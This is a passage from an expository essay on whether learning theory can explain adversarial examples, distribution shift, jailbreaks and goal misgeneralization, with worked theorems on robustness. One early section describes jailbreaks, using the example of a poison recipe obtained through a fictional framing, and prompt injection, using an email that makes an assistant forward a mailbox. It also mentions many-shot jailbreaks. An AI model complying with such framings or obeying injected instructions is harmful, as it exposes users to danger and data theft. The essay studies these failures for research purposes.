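# Can a Theory of Learning Algorithms Solve the Robustness and Safety Failures of Machine Learning?

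## The failures, and what it would mean for a theory to solve them

Machine learning produces software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer collects labelled photographs and runs a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots are all made with some version of this procedure, and they often work very well on inputs that resemble their training data. They also fail in ways that their average performance does little to reveal. A model may err because someone chose an input to fool it, or because conditions changed after training. A model that developers have trained to refuse dangerous requests may comply when a request takes an unfamiliar form. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what such procedures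 can learn, from how much data and with how much computation. Whether it could remove these failures depends on what causes them and on what counts as removing them.

### Learning from a single source

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a model. It consists of the architecture (the form of the network), the loss (a number measuring how wrong the model's answers are), the optimiser (the rule for changing the parameters to reduce the loss) and the rule for when to stop. Most current optimisers are variants of gradient descent. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes one step of gradient descent as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁). Each step moves the parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest, by a distance scaled by η, and the step is then repeated.

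Classical theory adds an assumption about where the examples come from. There is one source, the training distribution D. Every training example is an independent draw from it, and so is every example that the model will meet later. The standard error of a model h is then

P( h(X) ≠ f(X) ), with X drawn from D,

where f gives the right answer. It is the share of fresh examples that the model gets wrong, and a developer estimates it by holding back part of the data as a test set. The number of training examples that an algorithm needs to reach a given error is its sample complexity.

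For large language models, the assumption fails in the training data, before the model is deployed. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory for these models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that text gathered from the web is a heterogeneous mixture, not a set of independent draws from one source.

A second gap would remain even if the assumption held. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings fit the data, and as Vardi notes, most of them do badly on new examples. Training somehow tends to find settings that do well. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one function rather than others that fit the data equally well. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the optimiser and architecture without anyone specifying it. Theorists know that when a straight boundary can separate the data,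 gradient descent on a linear classifier moves towards the boundary with the widest margin on either side, although the loss contains no term for margins. They do not know what the implicit bias is for many networks in practical use.

### Low standard error, high robust error

Suppose that an adversary may look at each example and change it a little before the model sees it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, define the resulting robust error as

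P( there is some z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) ), with X drawn from D.

The change z can have size at most ε. Since the adversary may also leave the example alone, robust error is never lower than standard error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example that shows how much higher it can be.

The task is to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals y 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus independent random noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the right sign just under 52% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.04, four standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average errs about three times in 100,000. Suppose the adversary then shifts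 every feature by 0.08 towards the wrong answer, which is far less than the noise in each weak feature. The average moves from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the classifier is right only about three times in 100,000. Its standard error is close to 0% and its robust error is close to 100%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a standard and robust error of 5%, because a shift of 0.08 cannot turn +1 into −1.

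Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training examples. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training on this task ends with the fragile solution. If training instead lowers the average of each example's loss under the worst permitted change, it ends with the solution that is right 95% of the time with or without an adversary.

### The failures in real systems

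Much the same thing happens in real networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported them for deep networks. One model in the paper read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, more than four times as large, made it misread only 4.3% of those images. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the flaw is not specific to one training run.

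More than a decade of work has not solved the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that classifies small photographs with 94.78% accuracy, but with 0% accuracy when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The 0% figure is exact because the researchers have a working attack on every image. Any higher measured accuracy would be only an upper bound, since an untried attack might lower it. An informative test of a defence therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Showing that a model is robust takes a certificate, which is a proof, for one model and one input, that no change within a stated limit alters the output.

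Models can fail without any adversary when the data they are used on differs from the data they were trained on, which is called distribution shift. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without) was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. The network probably used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital and 1.2% of those from the other, and a network can identify which of the two an image came from, using the image alone, more than 99.9% of the time. Hospital is a useful predictor on the training distribution, since ranking patients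 by it alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

Language models have brought two more failures, jailbreaks and prompt injection. After the main training run, developers apply safety training, which should make the model refuse harmful requests and act as intended. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training should have prevented. For example, a model that refuses to give a user the recipe for a poison might provide it when asked to write a scene in which a chemist dictates the recipe to an apprentice. In prompt injection, the model follows an instruction contained in the text it is processing as if the user had given it. The user may be innocent. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise their email, one message contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, and the assistant forwards it.

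Both resemble adversarial examples in that someone chooses the input, but the formula for robust error fits them badly. The formula requires a stated set of permitted changes. Tsipras and colleagues remark that the right set depends on the application even for images. For text there is no obvious candidate, since a jailbreak can be a complete rewording many pages long. There is also often no single correct answer to compare the output with.

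In the remaining failure, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran capably to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout training, but going right earned exactly as much of it as going for the coin. A raw score can make this failure hard to see. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline agent did so in 55.50%.

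Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general pattern in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a model's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently in use, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training produces. They found a similar case in a language model. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic dialogues, each with two unknown quantities for the model to ask about. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

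### Five candidate causes

For adversarial examples, Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible causes: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; finding one takes too much computation; or, in their words, "We just have not found the right algorithm yet." The last is too loose to test. A sharper version holds that the algorithms in use lead somewhere else. The other failures also call for a possibility that Bubeck and colleagues had no need of, since their objective already included the adversary. That gives five:

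1. No robust solution exists. Every model with low standard error has high robust error, however one trains it, and only a change to the task could help.
2. A robust solution exists, but the data are too few to single it out. More data would remove the failure, and a bound on sample complexity would tell us how much more.
3. The data suffice in principle, but any algorithm would need an impractical amount of computation to find the solution.
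4. A robust solution is within practical reach, but the training procedure prefers another one that fits as well. A different optimiser, architecture or starting point could then remove the failure with the same data and the same objective.
5. The objective or the data never specified what the designers wanted. The model does well by the only standard it ever had, and the remedy lies in changing that standard.

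Bubeck and colleagues call their four possibilities mutually exclusive. I doubt that the five causes here are, because the diagnosis depends partly on what we require of a classifier. In the example with 10,000 weak features, no classifier is right 99% of the time both with and without the adversary, so the first cause applies if we require 99%. If 95% is enough, a simple robust solution exists, and the fifth cause applies because ordinary training misses that solution by minimizing an average loss that leaves out the adversary.

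The games show how hard it can be to separate the last two. In CoinRun, nothing in the training levels distinguished "reach the coin" from "go right", and placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. That looks like a gap in the data. Shah and colleagues built a different game, in which an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Yet in training it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up shields. The information was in the data, which points towards the preferences of the training procedure. But longer training episodes fixed this agent too. So when new data fix a failure, that is weak evidence that missing data caused it.

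### Three meanings of "solve"

At a minimum, solving a failure can mean explaining it after the event, and adversarial examples already have many explanations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up, much as the 10,000 small shifts do. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate dimensions for, so the features interfere with one another. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The images that a network confidently assigns to a class spread over some 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of the class, so every image is close to some that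 the network would confidently assign to that class. Each account explains the basic fact, but Gorton and Lewis say the field has reached no consensus on the mechanism.

In a stronger sense, a theory solves a failure if it predicts, before any test, which models will fail, on which inputs and how often. Salvatore and colleagues did part of this. They derived from their account that networks with lower-dimensional classes should be more robust, then found that pattern in 18 networks. There has been less progress on language models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), traces alignment failures to points where learning breaks down, such as shifted inputs, worst-case prompts and misspecified rewards. It describes most current explanations of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories". One of its examples is the many-shot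 jailbreak, a prompt padded with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

In the strongest sense, solving a failure means guaranteeing that it is absent. A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every input or adversary in a stated set. An accurate prediction of average behaviour can still leave room for disaster. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that a chatbot will give a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in a million. That rate would be excellent for spelling mistakes, but an attacker who finds the one request can send it repeatedly. For this reason, AISI holds that safety arguments from average behaviour give little assurance against people who can steer a model into rare states. Even a worst-case guarantee covers only its stated set, so a certificate against small changes of colour does not protect against rotation of the picture.

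These senses are not stages that must be reached in order. An engineer can sometimes prove a property of one finished network by exhaustive checking without learning why training produced it, and can predict error rates from a trend line without knowing the mechanism that produces them.

A patch is a repair that developers aim at failures they have observed and judge by tests, without explaining why the failures arise. It meets none of the three standards. For example, developers might add last month's jailbreaks to the safety training and check that they no longer work. This may be well worth doing, but it gives no grounds for predicting how the model will respond to next month's jailbreaks. The same technique can be a patch in one case and have a theory behind it in another. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a digit reader and saw its test error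 fall, which was a promising trick. Tsipras and colleagues describe this kind of training as minimising worst-case loss, and they prove what it achieves in a small example.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions in every case they cover. The result about 10,000 weak features is beyond dispute, but no proof about that example can show whether photographs are anything like it.

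Experiments can isolate a cause. Zech and colleagues resampled their X-rays into training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital had far more of the cases, the network did better on internal tests than a network trained on balanced data, but the gain did not carry over to the third hospital. So unequal disease rates alone can produce a gap between internal and external performance. These rates may not account for all of the original gap, and the researchers say they could not fully assess how else the sites differed.

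Measurements across many models and data sets show how general a pattern is. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten data sets with naturally occurring shifts, found that accuracy dropped outside the training distribution on every one, and that existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. It is harder to identify causes from such surveys. In the 18 networks studied by Salvatore and colleagues, low dimension might produce robustness, or some feature of the training might produce both.

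Case reports on deployed systems can reveal failures that laboratory tests might not simulate. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems that their operators left unchanged after deployment. All four performed worse than they had in validation, and the decline was more closely associated with late or missing inputs than with changes in the patients. Because the study covered four systems in a single organisation and had no controlled comparison, it cannot show how common such decline is elsewhere or prove that the late inputs caused it.

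## Proofs about the task: when a robust classifier exists and what it costs to find

Proving that a task has no robust classifier, or that one is hard to find, requires an exact definition of the task. Nobody has such a definition for classifying photographs, so the theorems concern simpler tasks, some of which resemble it more than others.

### Whether a robust classifier exists

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a seemingly easy task: telling which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a random point came from. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points only along their own sphere, which kept the right answer the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the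 inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If you colour one hemisphere of an ordinary globe of radius 1 and then extend the colour by 0.1 along the surface, it covers 55% of the globe. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a small photograph, it would cover all but at most one part in seven million. The squares of a random point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.018, and very few points are as far as 0.1 from the equator.

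*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to prove a theorem about every possible classifier. The argument has four steps.

1. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each class. At most one region can cover more than half of the sphere, so pick a class whose region covers half or less. Everything outside that region then covers at least half.
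2. Widen the outside by adding every point within a distance ε of it. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a set can grow when it widens, guarantees that no set covering half the sphere grows more slowly than a half sphere does. So the widened set covers at least 1 − 0.63·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere in n dimensions, whatever the shape of the region.
3. The remaining points are the safe ones, which the classifier labels correctly and which lie more than ε from any wrong answer. They cover at most 0.63·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
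4. The data need not be uniform. If the density of the class is never more than V times the uniform density, a random example of the class is safe with probability at most V times the figure in step 3.

Gilmer and colleagues used the same geometry to connect robustness with standard error. If a classifier in n dimensions is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. This limit holds however the classifier was trained. In 500 dimensions, it is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only about doubles the limit. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance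 was close to the limit, so those networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

But the theorem does not rule out zero error, which is easy to reach on this task. As Bubeck and colleagues objected, a classifier that measures the distance from the centre is both accurate and robust. The theorem shows that a small error rate implies nearby errors, but it does not explain why the networks made any errors at all.

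Images are points in a cube rather than on a sphere, since each colour value lies between 0 and 1. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the chance of a safe example is at most U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), where U is the class's highest density relative to the uniform density and ε is the largest straight-line distance the adversary can move an image. With uniform data and ε = 1, fewer than 3 examples in 10,000 are safe, even though a distance of 1 is small compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions. The result is much weaker when the adversary has a separate limit for each colour value, as in many benchmarks. For a limit of 8 steps out of 255, the formula gives about 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A tighter version helps only for classes whose region fills a small part of the cube.

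Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tried to get closer to real images by assuming, in Bubeck and colleagues' summary, that a function g produces each image from a vector of Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has its own isoperimetric inequality, in which half-spaces are the sets that grow most slowly, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains. A small change in the noise vector can therefore fool any classifier. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the corresponding change in the image is at most about L. Bubeck and colleagues reply that people classify images robustly and with few errors, so for real images L may be too large for the change to count as small. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, place Dohmatob (2018) in the same line of work, which they say does not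 yet support any conclusions about images or voice.

The theorem's weak point is its limit on density. On the sphere with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, it becomes vacuous once V exceeds about 7.4 million. A class needs very little structure to exceed this limit. If just 23 coordinates each have a fixed sign across the class, the class lies within one part in 2²³ of the sphere, and its density there is at least 8.4 million times the uniform one. Photographs have far more structure than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

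Shafahi and colleagues also showed that higher dimension does not by itself make classifiers less robust. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that the limit on robustness grows exactly in step with the image. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set with 3,072 colour values per image. The photograph classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has altered). They attribute this to photographs being more varied than digits and so less concentrated. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the measure of distance.

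Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data is concentrated, meaning that at least one class has nearly all its examples in a set of very small volume, at most C·exp(−nε) for some constant C. If the classes are equally common, this must hold for all of them. This is because a safe example must lie at least ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in twenty trillion of its volume.

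A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small set and the sets are mostly more than 2ε apart. It assigns every point within ε of a class's set to that class. Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues give an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and the other covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class's density rises without limit towards the fixed point, so no finite V exists and the earlier theorem does not apply. A flat cut separates the classes. The distance of the first class's examples from the fixed point is uniform between 0 and 0.1, so a change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of them across the cut, and almost no examples of the other class are near it.

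Human vision is the best reason to think that photographs resemble this case. People still recognise pictures after the small changes that fool networks, so a robust classifier exists, and by the theorem of Pal and colleagues the pictures must be concentrated. This also fits the low dimension that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for real photographs of one class. A robust solution therefore probably exists for changes too small to mislead a person, but Pal and colleagues do not offer a general method for finding it.

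*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) instead makes its assumption about the network. It proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, a common design for images, when their weights are random. The result holds for any constant depth and any width, and follows fairly simply from an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. Since training usually starts from random weights, this suggests that networks are vulnerable before training begins. The theorem does not address how training changes this vulnerability.

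### How many examples robustness takes

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to find from a limited sample. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much data is needed to find one in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ is unknown and has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. σ may be much larger, up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

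When d = 3,072 and σ = 3.7, which is half of d^(1/4), a single coordinate predicts the label poorly because the noise is almost four times the signal. But a linear classifier can use one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights w, and label a new input x by the sign of w·x. Both vectors contain the same θ up to sign, which contributes θ·θ = 3,072 to the score. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 820. The classifier makes an error only when the noise overcomes the signal, which is nearly four times that standard deviation. This happens about once in 10,000 inputs, so one example is enough for a very low standard classification error.

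Now an adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε. The most damaging change moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise and their absolute values sum to about 9,500. A shift of 0.33 in each coordinate, less than a tenth of the noise already there, therefore cancels the signal of 3,072.

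More examples help because averaging n of them reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n without reducing θ. While noise still dominates the weights, the adversary can lower the score by about 0.8·εdσ/√n. To keep this below the signal d, n must exceed roughly 0.64·ε²σ². In this model σ² grows as √d, so for a fixed ε the number of examples needed also grows as √d. For d = 3,072 that is about 55 examples, up to constants, compared with one for the standard task.

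Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%. The proof treats θ as random. After n examples, the best available prediction is that new positive inputs form a Gaussian cloud around some vector z and new negative inputs form an identical cloud around −z. If n is small, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε. The adversary can then subtract z from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, which puts both clouds in the same place, so no classifier can do better than chance. The same change works against every learning algorithm, so this simple model reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

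The result depends on the Gaussian noise. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. Linear classifiers cannot round and still need many more examples. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and when the researchers built a rounding step into their networks, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where a network with adversarial training withstood attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Such a gap is expected when there is too little training data, but the two simple models cannot be used to calculate how many photographs would close it.

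A lack of data can explain only part of the problem. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a known list of candidate classifiers includes a robust one, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Each extra example makes it less likely that a bad candidate still looks good, so even an exponentially long list does not require exponentially many examples. For the model of Schmidt and colleagues, Bubeck's method needs a number of examples proportional to d. Nobody has such a list for real images. If a neural network with m parameters could generate the images, the bound on the number of examples would be roughly proportional to m times the number of layers, which could be billions. In this theory, "few examples" means a number that does not grow exponentially, which may still be more than anyone can collect.

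Without any assumption about the training distribution, even this limit disappears. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves this for inputs made of bits and an adversary who may flip only one. For any non-trivial class of functions, there are distributions on which a polynomial number of examples is not enough to learn a robust classifier. Suppose the right answer is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits always agree in the data. No number of examples reveals which bit matters. But the two rules give different answers when the adversary flips one of these bits, so whatever the learner chooses, its robust error averages at least 50% over the two possibilities. CoinRun had the same structure, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training.

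### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Accuracy and robustness would conflict even with unlimited data in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where the first feature is right 95% of the time and the other 10,000 are weak. The adversary shifts the weak features of a +1 example so that they follow exactly the distribution they have in −1 examples. A typical +1 example under attack therefore has a first feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. An untouched −1 example whose first feature is wrong looks the same, so the classifier cannot treat the two differently.

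The typical case is 19 times as common as the misleading one (95% against 5%). To get the attacked examples right, the classifier has to get the misleading ones wrong, and each percentage point of standard error adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 1% standard error therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 5% standard error, the limit is 95%, which the first feature alone achieves.

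*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these changes do not produce proper adversarial examples. I think the objection has merit, because once the weak features have shifted, the evidence in the input as a whole favours the other label, and a classifier that changes its answer is making the best use of that evidence. Gourdeau and colleagues separate two definitions of robust error that this example conflates. One compares the classifier's answer with the right answer for the changed input, and the other compares it with the right answer for the original. Under the second definition, even the true function can have a robust error of 100%. This happens when the task is to say whether a string has an odd number of ones, because flipping any bit changes the true answer.

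The trade-off therefore arises only if an adversary can make examples of one class look like examples of another. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in standard image sets, images of different classes close enough to cause such confusion were too rare to appear in the test sets. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". This is good evidence that the toy example does not carry over to photographs, but the test sets are finite and well curated, and the paper does not claim that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole distribution. Well-separated classes guarantee that an accurate and robust function exists, but a network that learns from a limited sample may still lose accuracy as it gains robustness.

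### How hard the search is

The proof that few examples suffice relies on comparing every candidate classifier with the data, which could take exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues asked whether a faster method must exist. Proving that no fast algorithm exists is very hard, so they considered only algorithms that use statistical queries.

Such an algorithm learns from queries about the training distribution instead of individual examples. In each query, it chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, accurate to within τ. For instance, the function could be 1 when the label is "cat" and the top left pixel is dark, and 0 otherwise, so that its average is how often both are true. Gradient descent on randomly chosen examples fits this description, because each step relies on an average over the data. A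 learner with ordinary data can estimate the answers to T queries from about T/τ² examples.

Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task to defeat such algorithms. The two classes differ only along a few hidden directions and look like Gaussian noise in every other direction. Along the hidden directions, each class clusters around its own set of values, well away from the other's, but the clusters are weighted so that each class's mean, variance and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. An algorithm that measures averages can't tell the data from noise unless it happens to test the right directions, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Finally, they added one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other.

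That last coordinate makes the standard task trivial, since a simple linear classifier can read the label from it. An adversary who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase it, leaving only the hidden directions. About d examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier, but any statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if τ is exponentially small. The statistical query model doesn't cover some algorithms, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new input with individual training examples. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for those too but could not prove it.

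*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms by assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The generator in this paper has a trapdoor, so anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can recognise its output. The task is to separate generated strings from random ones. A classifier with the factors built in can do this, but no efficient learner can learn to do it from examples. As before, adding a coordinate that gives away the label makes the standard task easy but leaves the robust task infeasible.

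Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the robust classifier in this construction is efficient only if the adversary changes a small, fixed number of bits. The factors allow it to recognise an intact string, but if the adversary has changed any bits, it must try all possible corrections. Their solution was to add an error-correcting code, whose redundancy allows the classifier to recover a damaged string efficiently even when the adversary changes an eighth of the bits. Their proof also assumes less, only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Gourdeau and colleagues gave a still simpler proof, which assumes only that some ordinary learning problem is hard.

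These tasks are artificial, and nobody has proved anything similar for photographs. Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that anyone will. They proved a converse result, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, then the task provides a one-way function, and hence a way to encrypt messages. If the task has some further properties, it also provides a weak form of public-key cryptography. They would find it very surprising if classifying ordinary images gave rise to cryptography. They optimistically suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn one also exists, but researchers have yet to discover it.

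I find this a persuasive reason for hope, but it is not a proof. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the converse leads to no contradiction, and the argument rests on a judgement about where such functions are likely to occur. It also applies only to an extreme kind of hardness, in which one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner, so robust learning from photographs could still be hard in a weaker sense. Even a polynomial-time algorithm would be useless in practice if its running time grew as the tenth power of the number of pixels.

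Computational limits can also work against the attacker. Garg and colleagues constructed tasks in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce efficiently. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Adversarial examples still exist, because an attacker with unlimited time could forge a signature, but no efficient attacker can find them. They also constructed a task in which the classifier must always answer, with a similar gap between what unlimited and efficient attackers can do. Photographs do not come with such signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers could gain a comparable advantage. A theory might therefore protect a system that still has adversarial examples by proving that finding them would take too much computation.

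### How large the model must be

Even with enough data and computation, a network may be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that nearby inputs get similar outputs. Their law of robustness applies to models with p parameters trained on n points in d dimensions. If such a model fits the noisy training labels more closely than the true function does, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise.

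MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a network with a million parameters, the law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of √(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000) = √47, or about 7. On data scaled to a diameter of about 1, with labels −1 and +1, a model with a constant of 7 can move from one label to the other over a distance of 0.29. Lowering the bound to 1 would take 47 million parameters.

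The proof uses the geometry of the sphere again. It starts with one function of Lipschitz constant L, chosen before looking at the data, and labels that are coin flips. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so either the share of inputs where it is near +1 or the share where it is near −1 is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p. The law is close to the best possible, because a model with n(d+1) parameters can fit every label with a small Lipschitz constant by placing a smooth bump on each training point.

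How far this applies to real images depends first on what d means. Digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150, for which the law requires one to ten million parameters. With 15 dimensions, the bound for the million-parameter network falls from 7 to just under 1, which removes the difficulty. They compare their range with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They estimate that robust models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers had trained robustly for it had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison "highly speculative". The law also gives only a minimum size, so a larger network may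 still be fragile, and researchers have to measure whether size helps in practice.

The theorem depends just as much on its assumption that the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small smooth function might fit the labels perfectly, and the theorem would not rule this out. Even with noisy labels, a developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by stopping training before the model begins to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

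Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without the geometric property that the proof requires, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to training examples that depend on one another, among other cases. The 2026 paper also states the constants explicitly, and they greatly weaken the MNIST calculation. The bound divides by 2⁹, or 512, which reduces the 7 to less than 0.014 even under favourable assumptions about everything else. The theorem also requires a minimum sample size. At 95% confidence, 60,000 examples are enough only if the model's average squared error is at least 0.63 below the noise level. If 2% of the labels on a two-class version of MNIST were wrong, the noise level would be only about 0.08, so no model could meet that condition. The original theorem has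 similar constants. A sharper proof might improve them, but neither version currently gives a usable bound for a data set of this size with so little noise.

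## Proofs about training: how gradient descent can miss a robust network

When a robust network exists but training still produces a fragile one, the likely cause is the training procedure. To test this, theorists look for tasks where they can construct a robust network and also prove where gradient descent ends up. So far they can do both only for small networks and highly structured data.

### Margins in the space of weights

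Most of the proofs concern a two-layer network of the form

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

whose sign gives the predicted label, +1 or −1. Each term is a neuron, and the function max(0, ·) is its activation function, known as ReLU. Most of the theorems replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the steps become infinitely small.

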